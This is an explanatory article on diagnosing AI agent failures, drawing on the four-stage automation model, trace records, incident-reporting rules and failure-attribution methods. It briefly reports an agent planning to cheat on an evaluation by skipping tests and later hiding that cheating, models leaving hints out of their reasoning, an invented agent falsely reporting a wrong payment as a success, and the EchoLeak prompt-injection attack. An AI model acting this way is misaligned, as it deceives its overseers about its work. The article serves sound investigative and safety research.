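# Attributing AI agent failures to perception, analysis, decision or action

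## The four-stage model and the agents it is applied to

An AI agent is a large language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. People use agents to write software, compile research reports and shop online. When an agent gets a task wrong, someone has to work out why and decide where people should check its work in future. Both jobs require a way to divide up what the agent did. One candidate is a four-stage model from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. The model predates AI agents and splits automated work into taking in information, working out what it means, choosing what to do, and doing it.

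### Stages, levels and profiles

The four-stage model comes from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which names the stages information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. Shorter names for them are perception, analysis, decision and action.

Hospital care shows how the four stages differ. A monitor that draws a nurse's attention to an abnormal symptom automates perception. Software that combines several symptoms into a diagnosis automates analysis. Recommending a treatment is part of the decision stage, and an infusion pump that delivers the drug automates action. Each of these tools does part of the work that a nurse or doctor would otherwise do.

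Each stage can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The decision stage is the easiest to grade. At a low level of automation, the software offers a doctor a selection of treatments. At a higher level, it picks one and proceeds unless the doctor vetoes it, and at the highest level it chooses without the doctor. Perception can also be automated to different degrees. A monitor may display every reading and highlight the unusual ones, or it may hide the readings it classes as normal, so a nurse never sees the abnormal readings it misclassified.

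In 1978, Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, running from human control to computer autonomy. The 2000 model gave each stage its own level, so a system has four settings instead of one. These settings are largely independent. For example, a hospital can leave diagnosis entirely to software and have the physician choose the treatment, or it can have the physician make a diagnosis that triggers an automatic choice of treatment. A single scale would put both arrangements somewhere in the middle, although the physician's job is very different in each.

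Single scales are nonetheless still used in driving, where the industry standard has six levels, and now in AI. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's agents by risk, traces its approach to the 2000 model but uses a single scale of five levels. At the first level, the user directs everything the agent does. At the second, they plan and work together. At the third, the agent leads and consults the user, and at the fourth, it asks only for approval in specified risky situations. Assigning one number to each agent is convenient for people writing rules, but it omits information that a profile would include. For example, a user at the fourth level still approves risky actions, but the level does not show who, if anyone, reads the documents needed for a sensible approval.

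Parasuraman and colleagues offered the 2000 model to help designers decide which functions of a system to automate and how far. A designer would consider a type and level of automation, first ask how it would affect the performance of the people involved, and then weigh other matters such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions. Human performance came first because the model's central premise is that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it, and can give the operator new coordination tasks. This process doesn't involve explaining a failure after the event, when an investigator has one finished run and wants to find the cause. The four stages may be useful for design without being useful for diagnosis, so their use in diagnosis needs its own evidence.

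Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, criticized the model even as a design tool. In his view, the four stages refined the ten levels but kept their underlying message that full automation is the goal and that every gain in automation reduces human control. His counterexample is the surgical robot, which is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over an incision than an unaided hand could. He proposed separate axes for automation and human control, with most designers aiming to be high on both. The objection is stronger against a single scale than against a four-stage profile, which can record that the robot's action is highly automated while the surgeon makes the decisions. But it still applies within each stage, where the level runs from manual to automatic as if the human's share and the machine's had to add up to a constant.

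Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published level descriptions more seriously than expected. Their usefulness was still disputed in 2017, when Wickens responded in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* to doubts from another researcher, Kaber, about whether the scheme helps designers. Wickens claimed to be able to answer only some of those doubts.

### Why some systems have no ranking

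Researchers compare systems by their degree of automation, an ordinal measure that ranks them without measuring how far apart they are. Other things being equal, a higher level of automation within a stage counts as more automation, and so does automation at a later stage. A system with higher levels at more stages therefore also counts as more automated.

A system's profile can be written as its levels of automation for perception, analysis, decision and action, in that order, with 0 for manual, 1 for low and 2 for high. A system at (2, 2, 0, 0) has a higher degree of automation than one at (2, 1, 0, 0) because its level of analysis is higher and its other levels are the same. A system at (2, 2, 1, 0) ranks above both because it also automates decisions at a low level, and its levels at the earlier stages are no lower.

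A ward monitor whose only function is to hide all the readings it considers normal is at (2, 0, 0, 0). An adviser that suggests a few drugs after a nurse has read the instruments and a doctor has made the diagnosis is at (0, 0, 1, 0). The monitor is more automated than the adviser when they are ranked by level, but ranking them by stage reverses the order, and there is no further rule to break the tie.

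Arithmetic cannot settle how the monitor and the adviser rank. Multiplying each level by the position of its stage and adding the results gives the monitor 2 × 1 = 2 and the adviser 1 × 3 = 3, which puts the adviser ahead. But the 2 is only a label showing that "high" is above "low", and any larger number would do the same. If "high" is relabelled as 4, the monitor scores 4 and the adviser still scores 3, so the order reverses although neither machine has changed. Both scorings obey both rules. Ranking the pair properly would require a scale with real units that equates amounts of automatic perception with amounts of automatic decision, and nobody has shown how to build one.

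One agent might sift a whole mailbox unsupervised and give a clerk the three messages that matter. Another might suggest whether to pay an invoice that the clerk has already read. These agents automate different stages, so neither is more automated than the other, and a finding about how people are affected as the degree of automation rises can't be used to compare them.

### One pass round the agent loop

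The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares two companies' definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition is based on language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Anthropic's is more useful to an investigator because it describes a mechanism, while OpenAI's describes what the customer gets.

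*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an engineer's account of OpenAI's coding agent, describes that mechanism step by step. Software around the model assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, notes on permissions and the working folder, and finally the user's request, then sends it to the model. The model returns either a closing message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model produces a message with no tool call. The model also writes reasoning along the way, which the software keeps in the prompt with the calls and results.

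The scaffold is the software around the model (Bolin calls it the "harness"). The trace is the recorded sequence of inputs, written reasoning, tool calls and results. A step is one entry in the trace, usually a single model output and the tool result that follows it.

The model has access to the task only through the prompt, so a file's contents play no part in the run unless a tool has opened it. When the accumulated text nears the limit of what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a shorter substitute, which may omit details that were in the prompt earlier. The loop ends and returns control to the user when the model produces a message without a tool call, such as "I added the architecture.md you asked for", whether or not the message is true.

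In one pass through this loop, perception covers what enters the prompt and what the model picks out of it. Analysis is the reasoning about what that material means for the task. Decision is the choice of the next move, such as calling a tool, asking the user a question or stopping. Action is the tool call itself, including the values the model fills in, such as a file name or a sum of money, and the scaffold's execution of the call. The result goes into the prompt, and the next pass starts from perception.

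The four stages do not always fit what an agent does. Opening an email counts as an action, for example, but its purpose is to perceive the contents. The language model usually produces its analysis and decision as one passage of text, with no marked boundary between them. It may also call a tool after writing hardly any reasoning, so the investigator has to infer the analysis from the choice.

Other papers divide agents' behavior into similar stages. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) sort agents' errors by four functions in a repeating cycle (observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution). They warn that these are categories for the analyst and don't imply human-like mental states. *Beyond Static Responses* (2025), on language models in social science, uses the military strategist John Boyd's loop of observe, orient, decide and act.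 The most advanced kind of agent it describes completes the whole loop, monitoring a stream of email, taking the sender's context into account, resolving calendar conflicts and sending follow-ups unprompted. An ordinary chatbot, which only produces text in response to a prompt, may take part only in the last phase.

That last placing is odd under the 2000 model. A chatbot that condenses a long email has automated analysis, because the reader no longer does that analysis. The two schemes disagree because Boyd's loop, applied this way, classifies the machine's own activity, while the 2000 model classifies the human work that the machine has taken over.

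### The machine's error and the human's absence

The names of the four stages can describe two different things, which are easy to confuse. A stage label is an investigator's judgement about the stage at which the machine went wrong in a particular failed run. A profile is the set of stages that the human has stopped doing. It describes how an organisation has arranged the work, so it applies even when nothing fails.

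An agent that runs all four stages by itself can fail in any of them, so knowing which stages are automated does not show where the failures occur. Nor does knowing where an agent fails show whether the person working with it would catch the failure. An agent that tends to overlook documents may work with someone who still reads every document and will probably notice, or with someone who has not opened one in months. Learning that an agent fails mostly in analysis is therefore not enough to conclude that a person should check its analysis, because whether the check would work depends on what that person can still see and still knows how to judge.

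This may change over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI systems erodes the abilities people need for oversight, including critical thinking, skill at the task and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. This is a position paper that draws on decades of research into older kinds of automation and on early findings about agents. If its argument is even partly right, a company cannot determine whether people are able to oversee an agent by checking only once, when it installs the agent. It also cannot determine this from traces, because a trace may record that someone clicked "approve" without recording whether they had read what they were approving.

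The 2000 model was made to address questions about people, with human performance as the main criterion for evaluating a design. It was later used to label the machine's errors.

### An invoice for £4,180

An invented case shows how much people can disagree. A clerk in a company's accounts department has given an agent access to the mailbox and the bank account. The agent's run has six steps.

1. The clerk tells the agent to pay a supplier what the company owes.
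2. The agent searches the mailbox, which holds an invoice from the supplier for £4,180 and a scanned correction for £1,480.
3. The agent notes that the amount due is £4,180.
4. It considers whether to ask the clerk about the amount, and decides not to.
5. It pays the supplier £4,180.
6. It reports that it has completed the payment successfully.

The company owed £1,480 and overpaid by £2,700. The closing report describes the transfer accurately but is wrong about the task. Which of the four stages failed?

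There is a good case for attributing the failure to perception. The correction is a scanned image, so if the mail tool returns only text, the figure £1,480 may never have entered the prompt. Or the model may have received the image but failed to pick out the figure. Either way, the agent took in only one of the two amounts, and its later steps followed reasonably from what it had.

A second investigator might attribute the failure to analysis and point to step 3. If anything, such as a file name or a covering line, suggested that the second document was a correction, the agent had reason to suspect that £4,180 was out of date, even if it could not read the new figure. It still treated £4,180 as the amount due.

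Step 4 also supports a case for attributing the failure to decision. The agent could have avoided the loss without knowing the right amount, by asking the clerk. That would have taken a minute, and money is harder to recover than to keep. The agent considered asking and rejected it. Awkwardly, this explanation can be true together with either of the others, because a system may misread a document and also be too ready to proceed on its reading.

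Action is the hardest stage to blame, because step 5 did exactly what the agent had decided to do. But the money left the account at step 5, so an investigator who looked only for the moment of harm would stop there.

The choice of label matters because each label suggests a different repair, and the repairs are not interchangeable. A perception label suggests software that turns scans into text. An analysis label suggests an instruction about how corrections supersede invoices, and a decision label suggests a rule that the agent must ask whenever two documents give different amounts. That rule would not have been triggered if the figure in the scan never reached the model, because the prompt would have contained only one amount.

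Before the company used the agent, the clerk opened the post, compared the documents, decided how much to pay and paid it. The clerk's only remaining part in the process is the message in step 6. Suppose the company, having lost £2,700, now requires the clerk to approve each payment before it leaves. This returns part of the decision stage to a human, but the approval screen shows a familiar supplier and the sum of £4,180, and a clerk who has not opened the mailbox has nothing to compare that sum with.

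## What an agent's records show about each stage

The company that overpaid its supplier has a trace of the agent's run, and the competing explanations of the mistake rely on different parts of it. Some parts are events that the scaffold recorded as they happened. The others are the model's descriptions of its own reasoning, which are weaker evidence.

### From the prompt to the payment

The scaffold can save a copy of what it sends to the model. In the invoice case, that copy would show whether the scanned correction reached the model as an image, as text or not at all. If neither the scan nor the figure £1,480 is in the copy, the model cannot have used the figure, and the investigator can check the mail tool next. If the scan is there, it was available to the model, but the copy doesn't show whether the model picked out the figure. The investigator also needs a copy of the prompt from each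 step, because the scaffold may have shortened it and dropped a document between step 2 and step 5.

Analysis and decision leave no direct record except the model's written reasoning. Without it, outsiders may be unable to tell which stage failed, as happened with EchoLeak, a security flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make the underlying model reveal private data. The public advisories describe the attack but not how the model processed the email. Working from public information, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden commands for a trusted user's request, which would be an analysis failure, or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway, which would be a decision failure.

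The action stage has the best records. The scaffold can log each tool call, including the values the model filled in, and the tool's reply. If the model settled on £1,480 in its reasoning but entered £4,180 in the call, the error would lie in the action stage. If it entered £1,480 and the bank sent £4,180, the fault would lie in the tool or the scaffold. A reply of "payment complete" is only the tool's report, so the investigator needs the bank statement to confirm that the money moved.

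### The information an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues sort the useful records into three types: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. They match each record to the causes it can reveal, which may lie in how developers built the system, the circumstances of the run, or the agent's processing.

Activity logs cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including filters and any second model that checks the first. The user's prompt and outside material such as web pages show the circumstances, for example a vague request or a page with malicious instructions. Logs from the scaffold's components show faults in how developers built the system. Only the model's reasoning, its responses and actions, and metadata such as timestamps can help identify all three kinds of cause: circumstances, system faults and the model's processing errors. An input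 alone is therefore not evidence of a processing error. To find that the model overlooked a document, an investigator has to compare the prompt with what the model then wrote and did.

System documentation covers training methods, scaffold design and a log of changes to both. The log can show that an agent began to fail after an update. Investigators may also need access to the same model version with the same settings to reconstruct the run.

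Information about tools shows the circumstances the agent worked in, including what each tool allowed it to do, how it got access, which errors came back, and what state the tool was in before, during and after the run. For the invoice, the most useful item might be a note in the mail tool's documentation that the tool skips images.

Much of this material is private or commercially sensitive. Ezell and colleagues propose including redacted logs, the exact model version and basic details of the tools in the incident report. Developers and the companies deploying agents would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request. The user may be the only one who knows which accounts the agent could reach or how they had set up the browser.

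### Log formats and how long logs last

Developers have not settled on one format for agent traces. General software standards exist, such as OpenTelemetry, for following a request through a system's components, and PROV-DM, for recording where a piece of data came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on the subject and lists a unified format for agents among the open problems. The traces it describes can also hold memory operations and messages between agents.

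A complete list of events doesn't show how they relate. Wang and colleagues distinguish material that influenced an action from material that supports it by giving a good reason for it. For example, a false note in an agent's memory can cause a payment without supporting it. They call a connection a "candidate" link when content could have flowed from a document into a claim, but nobody has recorded whether that content supports the claim. Many of the links that an investigator draws from a raw trace are candidate links.

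Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-evident logs, in which any later change can be detected. This gap is serious when the company under investigation holds the only copy of the logs.

Logs also expire. When Ezell and colleagues checked in May 2025, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a usage policy violation. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If a company discovers an overpayment at the end of the quarter, the model's developer may already have deleted its records. The company can save its own traces, but the developer may be the only one with the model's full reasoning.

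Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping records longer when agents help with financial decisions or can make purchases. Privacy is a reason to keep less data, but Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that collecting less personal data can remove detail that investigators need to trace a sequence of events.

### What serious incident reports must contain

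The EU's AI Act has one set of rules for the most capable general-purpose models and another for AI systems in high-risk uses. The reporting duty for models came first, and it requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises them (Prighter, *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*). The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

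A voluntary code of practice gives developers one way to comply. The final text of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, as copied by the Future of Life Institute, lists nine items for a serious incident report, including the dates, the harm, the model involved and the chain of events. The report must also contain a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed. The list does not include written reasoning, although a developer could hardly explain an agent's decision without it.

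The deadline for the first report depends on the harm. A developer has two days after learning of its model's involvement in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. It has fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for infringements of fundamental rights. The developer can include the root cause analysis in a later report, and the final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

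Developers who sign the code must keep the documentation they gather for the reporting commitment for at least five years, but this need not include the full log of every run. The drafters justify keeping records in advance by noting in a recital that information may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before a developer learns of an incident.

The Act will explicitly require high-risk systems, in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 6 — 49)*. Amendments in 2026 postponed a separate duty to report serious incidents involving these systems. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and from 2 August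 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka.

An agent that pays suppliers would probably fall outside all of these requirements. A loss of £2,700 is unlikely to count as serious harm to property, and paying invoices does not obviously fit any of the listed high-risk uses. Its traces would survive only if the company or its software supplier had chosen to keep them.

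California requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the state's definition can cover events that have not yet harmed anyone. One example is a model that deceives its developers to get round their controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition. Recognising deception usually requires comparing what a model did with what it wrote, so the reliability of written reasoning also matters to regulators.

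### Whether written reasoning can be trusted

When an agent built on a language model pays an invoice, the same network reads the invoice, judges the amount due and requests the payment, producing its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It has no separate parts for these steps that an engineer could test alone, unlike a hospital ward, where the patient monitor, diagnostic software and infusion pump are separate products. The model's written reasoning is another output of the same network, and it may leave out whatever led to the payment.

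Researchers test for such omissions by asking a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The faithfulness rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint. In the best-known experiment, Chen and colleagues reported rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

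*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. The models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another, and a model's family and training method predicted its faithfulness better than its size did. Faithfulness also varied by kind of hint, and the models acknowledged the least-mentioned kind 35.5% of the time.

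These percentages depend on how acknowledgement is judged. When Young applied three ways of judging it to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The rates also come from short exam questions, so they shouldn't be applied to an agent that has worked through hundreds of tool calls. But in such an agent too, an input can change the model's output without appearing in its reasoning.

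Many models write a long draft, often called thinking, before the answer that the user sees. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a keyword analysis that found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the visible answers, so an investigator who has only the visible answers is missing the better record. Keyword counts can mislead, however, because a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even if the hint had no effect on the reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes that criticism and also challenges the hint tests themselves, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint.

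Reasoning that leaves out a factor may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since a few paragraphs of text can't describe everything a large network computes, and the omission doesn't make the rest false. But if the reasoning omits the one influence that led the agent to pay the wrong sum, it doesn't help an investigator find the cause, whichever term is used.

Written reasoning is still worth collecting. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose reasoning contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping software tests. Such a passage is good evidence of a failure in decision, but its absence is much weaker evidence against one, because the same research found that penalising a model in training for thoughts of cheating can lead it to hide the behaviour. In the invoice run, the note that £4,180 was due shows that the model arrived at that figure, but not that it overlooked the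 correction.

### Tracing a wrong token back to the prompt

Interpretability methods examine the network's internal calculations instead of its written account. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) applies one such method to failures from four standard benchmarks, including 300 from GAIA2, which tests agents on long tasks.

The method starts at the first token where the output went wrong and looks for an alternative that would have put it right. Before writing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The quantity to explain is the gap between two of these scores:

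Δℓ = ℓ(wrong token) − ℓ(right token)

Tan and colleagues kept only cases with a gap above 1, meaning the model favoured the wrong token by odds of more than about 2.7 (e¹) to 1. They then worked backwards through the network's layers, dividing the gap among the input tokens. Tokens with a positive share pushed the model towards the error, and those with a negative share pushed it towards the correct token. In one case, a small model wrote a comma after the user had forbidden them. The word "commas" in the instruction had not pushed the model away from the error, though it clearly did in a larger model from the same family.

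In the invoice run, the wrong token might be the "4" that opens 4,180 in the payment request, and the right one the "1" that opens 1,480. If the scan was in the prompt, the shares would indicate whether it made the model any more likely to choose the "1". Ordinary logs don't contain that information, and even with it, the stage that failed might remain unclear. A negligible share could mean that the model never picked out the figure, or that it read the figure but wrongly treated the original invoice as authoritative.

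The shares showed a pattern in most of the GAIA2 failures that Tan and colleagues could analyse. Across the four benchmarks, the most common pattern was too little weight on relevant tokens. But they could analyse only 17% of the GAIA2 failures, about 51 cases, and between 20% and 41% on the other benchmarks. They required that swapping in the right token put the model back on a correct course, and most failures had no pair of tokens that met their criteria. Mistakes that build up over several steps may have no single wrong token, and the researchers leave those to future work.

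All the models had fewer than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The method also needs access to the network's internals, which a company renting a commercial model doesn't have. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers set up secure access for investigators when an incident is severe enough. A £2,700 overpayment would not be, and people investigating ordinary failures will usually have to work with the records below.

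| Stage | Best available record | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The full prompt as sent to the model at each step | Which parts of the prompt the model used |
| Analysis | The model's written reasoning, including any hidden draft, read against the prompt | Whether that reasoning produced the conclusion |
| Decision | Written reasoning about the options, together with the tool call that followed | Influences on the choice that the model did not write down |
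| Action | The tool call, the tool's reply and the tool's own records | Why the model made the call |

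## Finding the step where the failure began

A stage label describes what went wrong at one step, so an investigator has to identify the step before naming the stage. The step that looks worst is often not where the failure began, because an agent builds each step on the text already in its prompt, and an error in that text can make later steps go wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes an agent that misunderstands its instructions at the first step but shows no sign of trouble until it enters an infinite loop. An investigator who started from the loop might blame a bad decision to keep repeating an action and add a limit on repetitions, but the agent would still misunderstand its instructions.

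In *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) use the term "downstream contamination" for the way an early mistake leads to later ones. In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes a web-browsing agent to an irrelevant page, and its attempts to recover also fail. Those failed attempts are easier to notice than the click, which looks like any other. A long trace can contain many such failures. In *AGENTRX*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) counted 295 failures in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share out web and file tasks. That is nearly seven per run.

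### The earliest correction that would have worked

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed the definition that most later work has followed. The decisive step is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, spell out the test. Take the failed run and replace the agent's action at step t with a correct one. Keep everything before step t as it was, and let the agent carry on from there. Let Z(t) be 1 if the new run succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then the decisive step is

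t* = min { t : Z(t) = 1 }

"Action" here means anything the model produces at a step, including a written conclusion, so the decisive step can belong to any of the four stages.

The later steps have to be free to change. If they stayed fixed, correcting an early misreading would have no effect, because the agent would still act on the misread figure.

The formula also assumes that someone can tell success from failure. That is easy for a question with one right answer and harder for a research report.

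We must also assume that the original action was a mistake. Otherwise, almost every failure would begin at step 1, since some opening move, however unlikely, would nearly always have led to success. In *Defa*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the earliest *erroneous* step and check whether a correct alternative was feasible at that point. But this requires a standard for what the agent should have done with the information it had, which the formula doesn't supply.

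Correcting that one step must also be enough to fix the outcome. Suppose an agent must add up two bills and misreads both. Correcting only one misreading leaves the total wrong, so no single step passes the test and t* does not exist. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines a decisive *set*, the smallest group of steps whose joint correction would recover the right outcome. Here the set would contain both misreadings. In practice, *FALAT* too concentrates on single steps, because the available test data label only one step per failure.

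Finally, a language model's output is partly random, so a second run from step t might succeed by luck or fail because of a new, unrelated mistake. Some researchers rerun the agent to check, but human annotators and most automated methods only estimate what a rerun would produce.

### Ways of searching a trace

Zhang and colleagues tested three simple ways of using a language model to find the decisive step. In the first, they gave the model the whole trace at once. In the second, they revealed the trace one step at a time, asked the model whether the latest step contained the error, and stopped at the first yes. In the third, they asked the model which half of the trace contained the error, discarded the other half, and repeated this until one step was left.

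Each method has a weakness. A model reading the whole trace at once can lose track of details if the trace is long. A model going step by step has to judge each step before seeing its consequences, and one false alarm ends the search. Repeatedly halving the trace takes only six questions for 64 steps, but one wrong answer discards the half that contains the error. If each answer independently had a 90% chance of being right, all six would be right only 53% of the time.

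Deng and colleagues repeated the three methods with newer models. With one of these models, GLM-5.2, reading the whole trace found the exact step in 17.9% of cases, going step by step in 27.2%, and halving in 31.5%. But reading the whole trace came within three steps of the right answer in 68.5% of cases, more often than the other two methods. That would be accurate enough for someone who wants to know roughly where to start reading, but not for assigning a stage label, because three steps can separate opening a document from acting on it.

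AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' system, gives the model more evidence. It first writes constraints that the run should satisfy. Some come from the tools' specifications and any written policy, and others from the task and the steps so far. Each constraint has a condition for when it applies and a check that the step either passes or fails. In one retail run, an agent looked up a product and reported "11 available T-shirt options". AgentRx generated a constraint that the number reported must match the tool's reply, recounted the options and logged the mismatch with the evidence. A language model then reads the trace and the log of violations and picks the decisive step, though it may overrule the log.

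The log raised accuracy from 29.9% to 42.7% on retail tasks, but only from 32.6% to 34.1% on Magentic-One's open-ended web and file tasks. One likely reason is that the retail agent had a written policy to check against and Magentic-One had none. A real violation can also be a symptom of an earlier error. In one Magentic-One run, the agent in charge wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded and planned on that basis. AgentRx missed this error and selected a content filter's block at step 51, long after the run had gone wrong.

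Two other systems, FALAT and DeFA, handle inherited errors by working out which steps relied on which. FALAT, from Rafi and colleagues, first describes how the task should be done, using the instructions, the tools and the wrong final answer. It leaves out the steps in between because a run that went wrong early can be consistent with itself afterwards. FALAT then compares the trace with this description, picks out suspicious steps and classifies the relation between each pair. A later step may build on an earlier one, repeat it, ignore it, correct it or introduce a new error, and some steps lead nowhere. If a later step corrected an error, FALAT drops the original error from the list. It keeps at most three candidates and has the model judge whether fixing each one would have produced the right answer.

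DeFA, from Deng and colleagues, links each tool request in a trace to its result and each conclusion to the steps that used it. It then flags suspicious steps, follows the links back to their sources and forward to their effects, and has a model choose among the candidates. When a trace is too long to analyse at once, DeFA works through it one segment at a time, keeping the full text of that segment and summaries of the rest.

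Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a run in which a team of agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, an agent called WebSurfer retrieved a table with one of the rankings. At step 16, an agent called Assistant compared the two lists. At step 19, the system answered five, but the correct answer was six.

The links run 12 → 16 → 19, and the error could have entered at any of these steps. The retrieval at step 12 was sound. Its table puts *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. In the comparison at step 16, Assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and counted *Wonder Woman 1984* among the top ten instead, so it found one match too few. Correcting that comparison or replacing the answer at step 19 would have led to the answer six. The formula defines t* as the earliest such step, so t* = 16. Human annotators had chosen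 the same step.

Assigning the stage label to either of the other two steps would have been misleading. Blaming step 12 would have led to improvements to the search tool, although the search had found the right table. Step 19 reported the count it received without changing it. If the table had lacked *Demon Slayer*, steps 16 and 19 could have read exactly the same, but the decisive step would have been 12. An investigator therefore has to compare what each step received with what it produced.

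DeFA's accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2% when Deng and colleagues kept the same candidate steps but withheld the links and their explanations from the final choice. Even with the links, DeFA often had the annotated step among its candidates but chose a different one. The annotated step was a candidate in 83.2% of runs, about 30 percentage points more than the share in which DeFA chose it.

### Results on the same 184 failures

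Most of these methods have been compared on one dataset, Zhang and colleagues' Who&When, which contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run by hand. Software assembled the teams for 126 of the runs, which average 9 steps, and people designed the teams for the other 58, which average 29.

In 2025, the best method found the exact step where the failure began 14.2% of the time, averaged over four test conditions. This was little better than random guessing, which Jin and colleagues later measured at 16.4% on the shorter traces and 5.8% on the longer ones.

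Results in late 2026 are much better. DeFA's 52.7% is for all 184 runs. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, gives each step an error score based on the internal activity of a model that reads the trace, rather than asking a model for an answer. It then raises the score of any step that later, suspicious-looking steps drew on heavily. Jin and colleagues' ReCast also uses internal activity but trains a separate network to recognise decisive steps. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models using only a prompt.

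| Method | Exact step, shorter traces | Exact step, longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.4% | 5.8% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% |
| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.0% | 39.3% |

With only a prompt, GPT-5.6 Terra beats every specialised system in this table on both shorter and longer traces, and Opus 4.8 beats them all on the longer ones. But the margins are small enough that a few traces could change the order. GPT-5.6 Terra's scores correspond to 33 of 63 shorter traces and 10 of 28 longer ones, and Opus 4.8's to 29 and 11. If GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy held across all of Who&When, it would find about 47% of the decisive steps, about six percentage points below DeFA. Much of the progress since 2025 may therefore come from better models.

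Long traces remain a problem, with DeFA's accuracy dropping to 17.2% on those of 33 to 130 steps. Early errors are also harder to locate. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that on Magentic-One runs, a model located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of the trace but only 8% of those in the first third. An early error leaves more time for symptoms to accumulate, and in Magentic-One it may not show until a whole plan has failed.

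### Whether there is one right step

These scores count a prediction as wrong whenever it differs from the annotators' choice, so they measure accuracy only if the annotators were right. The people who labelled Who&When marked between 15% and 30% of their annotations as uncertain, and they did not all agree when they reviewed those cases.

Some of that doubt arises because Who&When's traces contain what each agent produced but not the full prompt it received. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of the 184 runs, a developer could not reliably find the decisive step from such a trace. For those runs, a label made from the same trace must be partly a guess, so a method that disagrees with the label may not be wrong.

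Chen and colleagues built their own collection of 220 failed runs with complete traces, including prompts, tool records and a description of the system. A model found the exact step in 17% of cases when given only the outputs and in 30% when given the complete traces, a relative improvement of 76%. Its accuracy in naming the responsible agent rose by only 22%, from 54% to 66%. A reader can often guess who was at fault from the agents' roles, but finding the step depends on knowing what information the agent had at the time. An investigator therefore needs copies of the prompts to find the step as well as to judge perception.

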